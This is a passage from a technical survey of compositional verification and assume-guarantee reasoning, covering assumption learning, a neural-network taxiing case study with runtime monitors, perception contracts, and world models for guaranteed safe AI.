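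Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker adapted L* to systems with probabilities. Each assumption combines an automaton, which L* learns, with a minimum probability that the environment stays within it. Komuravelli, Păsăreanu and Clarke (2012), in *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples*, point out that the proof rule behind this method is sound but incomplete. A correct system may have no assumption of this kind, so the method may never terminate. A later method used a complete rule, but only for systems without non-determinism. It compares systems by the probabilities of their traces. This comparison is undecidable, so the later method may not terminate either.

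Komuravelli and colleagues recover completeness by checking instead whether the specification simulates the system, meaning that it can match every step the system takes. Both are transition systems in which an action leads to a probability distribution over next states. To match two distributions, the check may split probabilities. For example, a state with probability 1/2 in one distribution can match two related states with probabilities 1/3 and 1/6 in the other. Checking simulation takes polynomial time.

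A failed check produces a tree instead of a trace, because the evidence may involve several branches and their probabilities. Using trees also rules out ordinary membership queries, since the learner would have to guess the probabilities in the tree it queries. The learner therefore works only from counterexamples. It collects trees that the assumption must simulate and trees that it must not simulate, and merges states in the trees that must be simulated until it has a small system consistent with both collections.

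Learning an unknown system from such trees is undecidable in general, so the procedure may not terminate. The problem becomes decidable if the positive trees are finite executions of the target, as they are when the simulation check generates them. It is undecidable again if the learner must also propose a system with the fewest possible states every time. The user therefore has to choose between guaranteed termination and the smallest assumption.

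Komuravelli and colleagues' terminating version is the first complete and fully automatic learning method for compositional verification of probabilistic systems. Its guarantee applies only to checking whether the specification simulates the system. A system that passes this check inherits certain probabilistic safety properties from the specification, but one that fails may still satisfy them.

### Learning with abstraction

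Components with unbounded variables have infinitely many states, so a model checker cannot search them directly. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2013) combines L* with predicate abstraction, which groups states according to which of a finite set of conditions they satisfy. It uses both may and must abstractions. As in AGAR, the may abstraction has a transition if at least one state in a group can make it, so it can include behaviour the component does not have. The must abstraction has a transition only if every state in the group can make it, so it includes only real behaviour but can miss some.

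When M₂ is known, it is enough to use may abstractions of both components. The learning loop runs as before, except that whenever a check on an abstraction fails, the tool replays the failing trace on the real component. If the real component can perform the trace, the tool uses the result as usual. Otherwise, it computes weakest preconditions backwards along the trace, adds the resulting conditions to the abstraction and repeats the check. L* therefore receives only answers that are correct for the real components, and never has to restart when an abstraction changes.

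In one example, a sender reads a natural number x and replaces it with its remainder on division by 5. It then sends an "invalid" message if x > 5 and a "valid" message otherwise. The receiver produces no output for invalid messages, so sending one would violate the rule that inputs and outputs alternate. With only the conditions x = 0 and x > 0, the abstraction cannot rule out an invalid message, so the first check fails. The replay shows that a remainder on division by 5 never exceeds 5. After the tool adds the conditions x > 5 and x ≤ 5, the proof succeeds.

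The loop always terminates if each component's states fall into finitely many classes whose members behave identically from then on. Otherwise, it may add conditions forever.

If M₂ is unknown and the user wants the weakest assumption, may abstractions alone are not enough, because their spurious errors would make the assumption too strict. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu therefore check safety on the may abstraction and permissiveness on the must abstraction. An assumption that passes both checks is safe and permissive for the real component. If the component is deterministic at its interface with the environment, so is the must abstraction, and the permissiveness check needs no subset construction.

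### Repairing the component

For some infinite-state programs, no finite automaton can represent the weakest assumption. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (Frenkel, Grumberg and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which M₂ can set two variables x and y to 0, increase either by 1, and synchronise with M₁. The property requires x = y after synchronisation. If both variables start at 0, the weakest assumption permits synchronisation exactly when M₂ has increased them equally often, and a finite automaton cannot track an unbounded difference.

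Frenkel and colleagues therefore use L* to learn the traces of M₂ instead. They represent each program as a finite automaton whose letters are program statements, such as assignments, tests and messages, so these traces form a regular language. L* stops early if it finds a smaller assumption that completes the proof. Given a solver that can decide the conditions in the program, the method always terminates if the system is correct. In one experiment, M₁ and M₂ each had size 64 and the assumption had size 7.

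If the system is faulty, the tool changes M₂. In the main example, M₂ reads a password of at least four digits and sends it to M₁, which doubles it and sends it back. The property requires the result to differ from the original and to stay below 2⁶⁴, so a password of 2⁶³ violates it. The tool uses abduction to find a condition on M₂'s variables that rules out the failing path, namely that the password is less than 2⁶³. Adding this test to M₂ removes every failure of this kind at once, and the tool proves the repaired system correct in the next round.

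Some failing traces contain no tests on variables, only a bad sequence of actions. For these, Frenkel and colleagues compare three ways to remove the trace from M₂. In their automata, a trace counts as behaviour only if it ends in an accepting state. The exact method removes just the one trace. The approximate method also removes traces that reach the same final state by the same last transition. The aggressive method removes every trace that ends in that state. Two of their examples show the differences:

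| Original M₂ | Method | Time | Size of repaired M₂ | Size of assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| size 16 | exact | 4.27 s | 864 | 44 |
| size 16 | approximate | 0.28 s | 18 | 13 |
| size 16 | aggressive | 0.69 s | 16 | 12 |
| size 4 | exact | unfinished | none | none |
| size 4 | approximate | 0.21 s | 8 | 6 |
| size 4 | aggressive | 0.09 s | 4 (no behaviour left) | 1 |

In the smaller example, M₂ contains a loop that generates infinitely many failing traces, so removing them one at a time never ends. The tool can detect this when a failing trace without tests is longer than the number of states in the composed system. Such a trace must visit some state twice, and repeating the loop between the two visits gives infinitely many more failures. The tool can then switch to another method.

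Repair with added tests may also continue forever, since each round is only guaranteed to remove one failing trace. Because these repairs only restrict M₂, they can satisfy a safety property by preventing useful behaviour, as the aggressive method did in the last row. The approach also requires M₂ to be something an engineer can change. If M₂ models the physical world, a "repair" is only a further assumption about it.

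### Real time

Timing requirements make the set of possible observations infinite even for a small component. If a controller needs an acknowledgement within 5 milliseconds, an assumption has to constrain when actions happen as well as their order. Timed automata do this with continuously running clocks that transitions can test and reset. Finitely many classes of clock values are enough to check whether an error is reachable, because it usually matters only how the clocks compare with the bounds in the model and with each other, not what the exact times are.

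Computing or learning an assumption is harder than checking one. The subset construction does not extend to timed automata, because some non-deterministic timed automata have no deterministic equivalent. Learning is also difficult because a timed trace shows when each action happened but not which clocks it reset, and a wrong guess about a reset changes the meaning of every later test.

Learning methods for timed assumptions therefore restrict the kind of automata they learn. Some use event-recording automata, in which each clock measures the time since the last occurrence of a particular action, so the trace determines every reset. Others learn deterministic automata with a single clock and must also infer when it resets. One clock is not always enough. If two requests can overlap and each needs an answer within 5 milliseconds of being sent, the assumption has to time them separately. A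 one-clock assumption would have to be stricter, for example by forbidding the overlap.

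## Assumptions on a neural network: the airplane taxiing study

Computing a weakest assumption requires a model of the component but not of the environment, so the environment can include things nobody knows how to model, such as a camera and the neural network that interprets its images. In 2023, Păsăreanu and colleagues used this approach to derive requirements for TaxiNet, the network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an airplane along the centre line of a taxiway.

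TaxiNet takes a colour image of 360 × 200 pixels and estimates the plane's distance from the centre line in metres and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller steers according to these estimates, the plane moves, and the camera takes the next picture. Proving this loop safe by analysing the network would require knowing which images can occur at each position, in any light and weather. Some researchers train a second network to imitate the camera. An early taxiing study of this kind had to shrink the images to 8 × 16 greyscale pixels to make verification tractable, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024). Păsăreanu and colleagues instead left both the camera and the network out of the analysis.

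### Splitting the system

The component M₁ consists of the controller and the aircraft's dynamics. The environment M₂ consists of the camera, the network and the surroundings. The actions in their interface are updates, in which the dynamics sets the plane's true state, and estimates, which the network outputs. The safety property requires the plane to stay within 8 metres of the centre line and its heading to stay within 35 degrees of the line, because a plane at a larger angle is hard to manoeuvre.

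An LTS has finitely many states, so the model divides positions and headings into intervals. The coarsest version has three of each. The plane is at the centre if it is within 2.7 metres of the line, and otherwise it is on the left or the right. Its heading is straight if it is within about 11.7 degrees of the line, and otherwise it points left or right. The controller chooses between three commands:

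| Estimated position | Pointing left | Straight | Pointing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| Centre | turn right | go straight | turn left |
| Right | go straight | turn left | turn left |

The dynamics are equally coarse. If a plane with a straight heading turns left, it ends up one position further left and pointing left. If it then goes straight, it moves one more position left. If it turns right instead, it keeps its position and straightens out. A plane that moves past the outermost position has left the taxiway, and one that turns further in the direction it already points has exceeded 35 degrees. Every run starts at the centre with a straight heading.

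Păsăreanu and colleagues first checked M₁ with perfect estimates and found no violation, so any violation had to come from a wrong estimate. They then allowed every estimate at every step, however wrong, and computed which ones the assumption has to rule out.

### Updates that the network cannot refuse

The original construction lets the environment refuse any interface action, but a perception system cannot refuse an update. The remedy, as described earlier for the faulty valve controller, is to propagate errors backwards over updates as well as internal steps. The assumption then forbids only estimate transitions.

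Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that the result is still the weakest assumption over updates and estimates. The proof relies on these two kinds of action alternating and on the perception system reading every update.

In the published model, a bad command leads to the error state without any update in between, so the change makes no difference. It would matter in a model where the safety limits are a condition on the updates.

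### One requirement in detail

The assumption over updates and estimates is an automaton, so checking a network against it requires a sequence of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues also extract local requirements, which apply to one image at a time. Their algorithm finds each state of the error automaton from which some estimates lead directly to an error. For every update that leads into that state, it adds the requirement that if the plane's true state is the one in the update, the estimate must not be one of those that lead to an error.

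Take a plane that is on the right and pointing right. It is between 2.7 and 8 metres from the line, at an angle of between 11.7 and 35 degrees. Going straight would take it off the taxiway, and turning right would take it past 35 degrees, so it has to turn left. Three estimates make the controller turn left:

- right, pointing right (the correct estimate)
- centre, pointing right
- right, straight.

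The network may therefore get either the position or the heading wrong in these ways, but not both. If it outputs "centre, straight", the controller goes straight and the plane leaves the taxiway.

A large estimation error can be acceptable while a small one violates the requirement. If the plane is 7.9 metres to the right and the network estimates that it is 2.5 metres to the left, the estimate is off by more than 10 metres, but it is acceptable as long as the estimated heading points right. Now suppose the true values are 2.8 metres and 12 degrees and the network outputs 2.6 metres and 11 degrees. Both errors are small, but together they change the estimate from "right, pointing right" to "centre, straight", which violates the requirement.

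The generated automaton gives these requirements for the seven true states that the model can reach:

| True state | Unsafe commands | Acceptable estimates (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | none | 9 |
| Centre, pointing left | turn left | 6 |
| Centre, pointing right | turn right | 6 |
| Left, straight | turn left | 6 |
| Right, straight | turn right | 6 |
| Left, pointing left | turn left, go straight | 3 |
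| Right, pointing right | turn right, go straight | 3 |

An ordinary accuracy test accepts only one estimate in each row. Păsăreanu and colleagues publish the real network's error rates for position and heading, measured on 11,108 images, and their model treats the two kinds of error as independent. On these figures, the network's estimate is exactly right about 31% of the time both when the plane is on the left pointing left and when it is on the right pointing right. But the estimate is acceptable 97% of the time in the first case and only 74% in the second. An accuracy test would therefore rate the network equally in both cases, although it is about nine times as likely to cause a violation in the second.

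If the perception system meets all the local requirements, it satisfies the weakest assumption, so the whole system is safe. The whole system can also be safe when the perception system violates some local requirements, because these also apply to true states that the plane would never reach with that particular network.

Local requirements can also relax the training objective, since the network no longer has to learn distinctions that don't affect safety. Păsăreanu and colleagues left this to future work, although their industry partner was already using the requirements to work out what to demand of the network. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) pursues a similar idea by fine-tuning perception models with a reward based on safety rules for the whole system. In simulation, the resulting systems were safer than those with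 ordinary perception models, but this doesn't test generated requirements because the reward didn't use them.

### A monitor that sees only the estimates

Someone can label each image with the plane's true state during testing, but that state is usually unavailable in operation, which is why the system needs the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore computed a second assumption that uses only the network's estimates, so it can run as a monitor on the network's output.

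In the coarsest version, this assumption has seven states, one for each true state in the table above. The model is deterministic and starts from a known state, so the estimates determine the commands and the commands determine where the plane is. The monitor computes the plane's state from the commands since the start and checks whether the next command is safe in that state.

Suppose the first estimate is "centre, pointing left", although the plane is pointing straight. The controller turns right, and the plane is now on the right and pointing right. From here, the monitor accepts only the three estimates that produce a left turn. If the network outputs "centre, straight", the monitor triggers, although the same estimate would have been harmless one step earlier.

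Leaving actions out of the alphabet can make an assumption stricter, as the section on alphabets explained. The estimate-only assumption is so strict that even a perfect network fails it when tested by itself. Given two consecutive images of a plane on the left with a straight heading, such a network correctly outputs "left, straight" twice. The assumption forbids the second estimate because two right turns from the starting position would exceed 35 degrees. The assumption over updates and estimates does not have this problem because it treats the two images as a history that cannot occur. The estimate-only assumption is therefore suitable for monitoring the closed loop or testing on image sequences from complete runs, but not for testing on arbitrary images.

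With finer grids, Păsăreanu and colleagues obtained these results for the estimate-only assumption:

| Positions | Possible estimates | States of M₁ | States of the assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 15 | 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
| 51 | 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

The assumption stays small because it only has to track the plane's true state. There are three such states for every position, minus two in total that the model cannot reach. Between the last two rows, the component becomes about four times as large, but the computation takes 28 times as long. A model with several more variables, such as speed and wind, could become too large for this method.

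### How often the monitor triggers

A monitor that constantly stops the plane would be safe but useless, so Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated how often this one would trigger. They built a probabilistic model of the system in which the network's measured error rates determine its estimates. Using the model checker PRISM, they confirmed that the monitored system never violates the safety limits and calculated the probability that the monitor triggers within a given number of steps. This probability tends to 1 as the number of steps grows, but much more slowly for the more accurate of two versions of the network.

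The limit of 1 is unsurprising, since even a small chance of a bad estimate in each round makes one almost certain eventually. The chance that the monitor triggers within a single taxi run matters more, and the published error rates are discouraging. They imply that a plane at the centre with a straight heading has a 29% chance of making an unnecessary right turn. It is then on the right and pointing right, where 26% of estimates are unacceptable. Adding the smaller risk on the left gives a probability of about 8% that the monitor triggers on the second estimate.

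When the monitor triggers, a fallback has to take over. In her slides for the study, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu proposes going to a "safe fail state" and acknowledges that blocking the system is safe but prevents it from operating. In the probabilistic model, the run ends when the monitor triggers, but a real plane is still moving. The monitor acts before the controller does, so the plane is still within its limits then, but if it is on the right and pointing right, going straight for one more step takes it off the taxiway. The fallback has to stop or turn the plane before that happens. The model contains no brakes, so the proof does not show that this is possible.

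One way to reduce the number of stops is to take another image when the network's estimate is probably wrong. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, detect such cases with rules about the network's internal activity. The system aborts only after several images in a row fail this check. About 82% of the images passed, and heading accuracy on those was 76%, compared with 70% on all images. The check lowered the calculated probability of leaving the taxiway, and aborts were very rare. Unlike the generated monitor, this check can let a dangerous estimate through.

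### What the proof assumes about the aircraft

The method of Păsăreanu and colleagues implicitly covers any environment condition that affects the plane only through the estimates, such as fog, glare, a damaged lens or an adversarial image. They say it covers all environment conditions, but it leaves out those that directly affect how the plane moves. The model has no wind, skidding or speed, and each command has exactly one result.

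For example, if the camera freezes on its first image, the network keeps outputting "centre, straight" and the controller keeps steering straight. In the model, the plane starts on the line and never drifts, so it stays safe and the monitor never triggers. On a real taxiway, the plane would eventually drift off the line, and the monitor would still not trigger. Testing the network against the local requirements would reveal the fault, because its estimate is wrong whenever the plane is near the edge and pointing outwards.

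The monitor can also stop a perfect network. Suppose wind pushes the plane to the left and the network correctly outputs "left, straight". The controller turns right, but the plane takes more than one step to respond, so the next estimate is again "left, straight". The monitor's calculation already places the plane on the right, pointing right, so the monitor triggers.

The coarsest model also leaves out the ordinary situation in which a plane returning to the line from the left is still on the left but pointing right. A right turn moves the plane from the left to the centre in a single step, so the model never enters this state and there is no local requirement for such images. A finer grid mostly fixes this omission, but it does not make the motion more realistic. The plane still moves one position per step, which is over 5 metres with three positions and about 16 centimetres with 101,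 and the model does not relate either distance to a real speed.

The obvious remedy is to add uncertain motion to the model and recompute the assumptions. The assumption over updates and estimates still works if the controller can correct the drift when the estimates are good. The estimate-only assumption probably does not, because if the wind can move the plane sideways at any step, no fixed sequence of commands is safe against every possible wind, and the assumption would eventually have to forbid every estimate.

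Accepting a small probability of error makes monitoring possible again. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes monitors for systems whose hidden state changes at random. An L*-style automata-learning algorithm proposes a monitor, and a verifier searches for an observation sequence that the monitor classifies wrongly. The prototype learned monitors with over 100 states and proved them correct on 10²² traces. These monitors still depend on the probabilities in the model.

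### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois starts from the same question, which is what estimates a controller can tolerate, but uses data from the actual network to answer it. In an early version, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, replace the camera and network with a function from each true state to a set of possible estimates. They construct it in two steps:

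1. Divide the true states into regions and fit a linear function to the network's estimates in each region. This gives the centre of each set.
2. Analyse the controller's code to find the largest set around that centre that keeps the system safe.

The resulting abstraction is safe by construction, but the real network may produce estimates outside it. Hsieh and colleagues measured how often the estimates fell inside the abstraction for a lane-keeping car and a farm robot in simulation. Under some conditions more than 90% did, but in other parts of the state space the match was poor.

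*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) defines a perception contract as a relation between true values and estimates. For any pair in the contract, a controller that acts on the estimate preserves an invariant that guarantees safety, whatever the values of other variables such as speed. In one example, a car is on a three-lane road but the network detects only two lanes. This mistake is harmless at low speed, so a monitor that checks only the invariant would accept it. The contract excludes it because it would be dangerous at a higher speed.

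The set of all pairs that preserve the invariant is the closest counterpart to a weakest assumption. Astorga and colleagues warn that this set may be too complex to write down in any reasonable logic when variables are continuous and motion is non-linear. Their tool therefore looks for a simpler contract that contains every safe pair in the training data. A decision-tree learner proposes a contract, and a solver looks for a pair in it that breaks the invariant.

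They tested this on the lane-keeping car with 24,144 images, divided into 40 regions of true states. In the most successful configuration, the tool found a contract for every region. On new simulated runs, the contracts classified over 99.8% of pairs correctly for regions with only safe training images, and 80% to 89% for the other regions. The guarantee is slightly weaker than it sounds, because the tool accepted a contract without a proof when the solver returned only spurious counterexamples.

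The choice of invariant also matters. Astorga and colleagues first used an invariant that required the car to get closer to the centre line at every step. Near the line, even a tiny error in the estimate can put the car on the wrong side and violate the invariant, although the car is in no danger. They had to relax the invariant before the contracts would cover such cases. The taxiing study avoids this problem by working backwards from the safety limits, which it can do only because its model is finite.

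A contract is fitted to one network, so it is a poor requirement for a replacement. A new network may make different errors and violate the contract but still be safe. Similarly, an environment can violate an assumption from an L* run that stopped early and still be safe. The assumption for TaxiNet is generated without data about the network, so it applies equally to any replacement.

Checking a contract in operation requires the true values, so Astorga and colleagues recommend doing so at test sites with extra sensors. In later work, *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) reverse the contract so that it takes an estimate and returns a set that contains the true value with high probability. A quadcopter landed safely with this method but not without it.

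Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) apply the idea to cruise control in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. Their controller acts on the riskiest state in the set, for example the one in which the car ahead is closest. This prevented the violation in 33 of the 45 simulated scenarios where the original system was unsafe. They attribute the other 12 violations to sets that did not contain the true state. The corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average, so a system like TaxiNet may do better to respond to a doubtful estimate with this kind of caution than to stop.

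### From worst cases to probabilities

A network either satisfies an assumption or doesn't. If it violates the assumption even occasionally, the proof no longer applies, and the assumption doesn't measure how dangerous the system is. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to contract-based methods in general, and much of the recent work on taxiing calculates probabilities instead.

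Watson and colleagues divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network classified the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They then calculated the highest probability that an unmonitored plane strays too far within 40 steps, if it starts at the centre with a straight heading at least 90% of the time:

| Light | Probability of error |
|---|---|
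| Bright throughout | 3% |
| Dark throughout | 55% |
| Both kinds of image pooled | 31% |

The pooled figure describes neither condition. The earlier estimate of how often the monitor triggers has the same problem, because it also came from a pooled set of images. The generated assumption does not change with the light because it does not depend on the images.

Watson and colleagues also compute a weakest precondition. For a fixed sequence of light conditions, let b(s) be the probability of an error if the plane starts in state s. If the starting state is random, the overall probability of an error is the average of b(s), weighted by the probability of each s. The weakest condition on the starting distribution that keeps this probability within a bound ε is therefore that the average is at most ε.

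*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) returns to run-time protection, with simulated taxiing as its case study. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates a network on labelled data so that it outputs a set of states containing the true one with a chosen probability. A shield then allows only steering commands that are safe in every state in the set. Unlike the TaxiNet monitor, the shield bases its decision on the current image, so it does not lose track of the plane when the wind moves it. However, its guarantee is only probabilistic and holds only while new images resemble the calibration data.

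## Stating what a world model must get right

In the taxiing study, the environment was a camera, a neural network and whatever was in front of the camera. Some AI safety researchers want proofs about AI systems whose environments are much larger and may include power grids, hospitals and people. No world model can describe all of that, but a weakest assumption could identify which parts of the model have to be accurate.

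### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that safety-critical AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee. Three components produce it:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

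They argue mainly that testing cannot provide such a guarantee. Testers can miss serious failures, and test results carry over only if the inputs in deployment resemble the test inputs. Users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. A world model lets the verifier check outcomes as well as outputs, which matters because whether an action harms someone depends on what happens afterwards.

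In the formal definition, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. Each distribution describes ordinary chance. If the set contains several, there is also Knightian uncertainty, meaning that nobody knows which distribution is right, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people similarly, as a set of possible behaviours, because a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable may be impossible. An LTS is a simpler world model that lists what can happen next without assigning probabilities.

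"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by the safety each would provide. Level 0 has no model. Level 1 is a black-box simulator, level 2 a learned collection of causal models, and level 3 a set of causal models that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical laws. At level 5 the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is necessary, which corresponds to the verdict "true" in the direct construction. One system can mix levels, with strong models of its engineered parts and weaker ones of its social effects.

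The definition requires the model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification. Where feasible, the model should overapproximate these effects, meaning it may include some that never happen but must not exclude any that do. It does not have to be complete or make precise predictions. The right level of detail depends on the specification and the context of use, but the definition gives no method for finding it.

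Some applications need a familiar kind of world model. When an AI system translates code from C to Rust, the world model consists of preconditions on the program's inputs and a threat model of what an attacker can do. For others, such as medical diagnosis, the proposed world model is a model of the human body.

### The proposal in 2025 and 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is developing these ideas in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical industries behind a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA later cancelled the selection of a specialist machine-learning team. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary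 skills anyway.

By May 2026 Nora Ammann was the director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, Ammann reports that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, and considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active work on world models and proof certificates alongside an open call for cybersecurity projects.

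*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes both compositional verification and world models with formal guarantees in its research agenda, but acknowledges that such models are still hard to build.

As AI agents do more of the proving, Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit. The programme therefore funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and edge cases. Dalrymple and colleagues mention techniques that split an AI system into components and automatically infer contracts between them. A generated assumption would be useful for both purposes, but only if it also applies to the boundary between the AI system and the world.

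### From the model to the world

The following link between world models and weakest assumptions, and the temperature example after it, follow from the definition of a weakest assumption. The link does not come from Dalrymple and colleagues.

Let C be the AI system's controller, W the world model and E the actual world. Let P be a safety property in the narrow sense, so that every violation shows in a finite trace. (Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly.) Let A_w be the weakest assumption for C and P over the complete interface. W and E are both environments of C, so the definition applies to each of them:

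- C is safe in W exactly when W satisfies A_w.
- C is safe in E exactly when E satisfies A_w.

A verifier can prove that C is safe in W, but people need C to be safe in E. The usual way to bridge this gap is to require that W cover E, meaning that every trace of E over the interface is also a trace of W. Then

traces(E) ⊆ traces(W) ⊆ traces(A_w),

so E satisfies A_w and the guarantee carries over. These are the same two inclusions that an assumption had to satisfy to complete a proof about M₁ and M₂. The world model takes the place of the assumption, and the world takes the place of M₂.

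Coverage is sufficient but not necessary, because C is still safe when E does things that W excludes, as long as A_w permits them. Excluding a trace from W amounts to claiming that the trace never happens in E. This claim has to be true only if A_w forbids the trace. The traces that A_w forbids are therefore a complete list of what the model has to get right for this controller and this property.

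A verifier can check C against W without computing the weakest assumption, A_w. But A_w is useful when the world model is in doubt or likely to change, because engineers can compare new evidence about the world with A_w without another proof about C. In the ranking of world models, a level-5 guarantee covers all possible worlds. When no such guarantee exists, A_w separates the worlds in which C is safe from the rest.

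A separate check should confirm that W never blocks every action, which would make C vacuously safe.

### A temperature controller

Suppose a temperature starts at 7 and must not exceed 10. In each step, the controller adds 1 if the temperature is below 8 and otherwise subtracts 1. The world then adds a disturbance d, a whole number from 0 to 3. The component includes this arithmetic, so the environment's only actions are the four values of d.

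| Temperature | After the controller acts | Safe disturbances | Next temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | d ≤ 2 | 8 to 10 |
| 8 | 7 | any | 7 to 10 |
| 9 | 8 | d ≤ 2 | 8 to 10 |
| 10 | 9 | d ≤ 1 | 9 or 10 |

A disturbance of 0 is safe at every temperature, so the world can always avoid a violation, and propagating errors backwards adds no further restrictions. The controller brings both 7 and 9 to 8, so these temperatures have the same future and merge into one state. The weakest assumption therefore has three states besides the error state: "7 or 9", "8" and "10". Less disturbance is tolerable at 7 than at 8 because the controller is still heating at 7, though an engineer might have expected the danger to rise steadily with the temperature.

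The world model "d ≤ 1 always" satisfies this assumption, so the controller is safe in it. The model "d ≤ 2 always" does not, because it allows two disturbances of 2 in a row, which take the temperature from 7 to 10 and then to 11.

Suppose that in the real world, d = 3 sometimes occurs at temperature 8, while d ≤ 1 at every other temperature. The model "d ≤ 1 always" is then false, but the controller is still safe because any disturbance is harmless at 8. The model excludes eight combinations of temperature and disturbance (2 and 3 at each of four temperatures), but safety requires excluding only four of them: 3 at 7, 3 at 9, and both 2 and 3 at 10.

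A model can also be too cautious. If d never exceeds 1 in the actual world, the model "d ≤ 2 always" covers the world, but the proof fails. The engineer only has to tighten the model at 10, because "d ≤ 1 at 10, and d ≤ 2 elsewhere" passes. So only the measurements at 10 have to distinguish a disturbance of 1 from one of 2.

The same distinction improves a bound in the original proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the model "d ≤ 1 always" is wrong in 1% of steps, the bound for 100 steps is about 37%. But if all the errors occur at 8, the controller is certain to stay safe. Counting only the errors that the weakest assumption forbids gives ε = 0 and a bound of 100%, which is correct.

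For monitoring, however, the stricter model is more useful. In this example, a disturbance that violates the weakest assumption immediately pushes the temperature above 10, so an alarm then comes too late. A monitor for "d ≤ 1 always" also reports harmless violations, such as a disturbance of 3 at 8. The system can keep running after such a report, but the model is wrong and the claims about 7, 9 and 10 need rechecking.

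Model-based reinforcement learning has a related idea called decision-aware model learning, which trains a model to be accurate where its errors would change the agent's decisions. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was the hardest part to model, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Success on average is not a safety guarantee, however, and the approximation had no certified error bound. A model trained for average performance may also be inaccurate for a rare disturbance at 10, which is the case it must get right for the temperature controller.

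The split between component and environment determines how informative the assumption is. In the example, the component includes the rule that heating adds exactly 1. If the engineer doubts this rule and moves the temperature into the environment, the controller sends commands and receives temperatures. The weakest assumption is then that the temperature never exceeds 10 in response to those commands, which just repeats the original requirement. For the assumption to be useful, the component must therefore include some trusted knowledge of the world, such as the aircraft's motion in the taxiing study. That knowledge must also be correct, and the generated assumption does not list it.

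### Deviations from a normal environment

Engineers often have a model of normal conditions and want to know how far the world can depart from it before their system becomes unsafe. In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues compute this for finite-state systems. They define a deviation as a set of transitions added to the model of the environment. A system tolerates a deviation if it remains safe with those transitions added, and its robustness is the set of all the largest deviations it tolerates. The user can exclude deviations that are physically impossible or irrelevant.

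The algorithm adds every possible transition between the environment's existing states, composes the result with the system and the property, and looks for ways to remove added transitions until no error is reachable. This takes exponential time in the worst case. Each case study took less than five seconds with a heuristic that skips redundant combinations, and none finished within five minutes without it.

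The main case study is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed several patients through overdoses. An operator normally types "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, presses Enter, waits for a message that the beam is ready and then presses "b" to fire. The property requires a component called the flattener to be in place whenever the machine fires X-rays. When the operator follows these steps, ordinary model checking finds no violation in the Therac-25 or its predecessor, the Therac-20.

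The two machines tolerate different deviations. If the operator selects electrons, presses the up arrow and changes the selection to X-rays, the Therac-20 is still safe because a hardware interlock blocks the beam until the flattener is in place. The Therac-25 has no interlock, so a fast operator can fire the beam before the flattener arrives. Meira-Góes and colleagues then changed the model of the Therac-25's software to ignore all keystrokes between the ready message and the arrival of the flattener. With this change, the Therac-25 tolerates exactly the same deviations as the Therac-20. The study shows that the method can find such a fault in a suitable model, but because the fault was already well known, it does not show that an engineer would have built that model before the accidents.

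Their other case studies also involve people who depart from a procedure:

- A voting machine is unsafe if a voter enters a password and leaves before confirming the vote, because a corrupt official can then change it. Weakening the property, so that it only forbids the official to confirm a vote, does not make the machine tolerate any more deviations. An official who can confirm can also select a candidate. Requiring the password again at confirmation might fix this.
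- A model of London's Oyster travel card tolerates no deviation at all. The property is that nobody starts a journey with one card and ends it with another.
- A pump that lets patients control their own pain medication tolerates some changes in the order of the nurse's actions, but not someone unplugging it during treatment.

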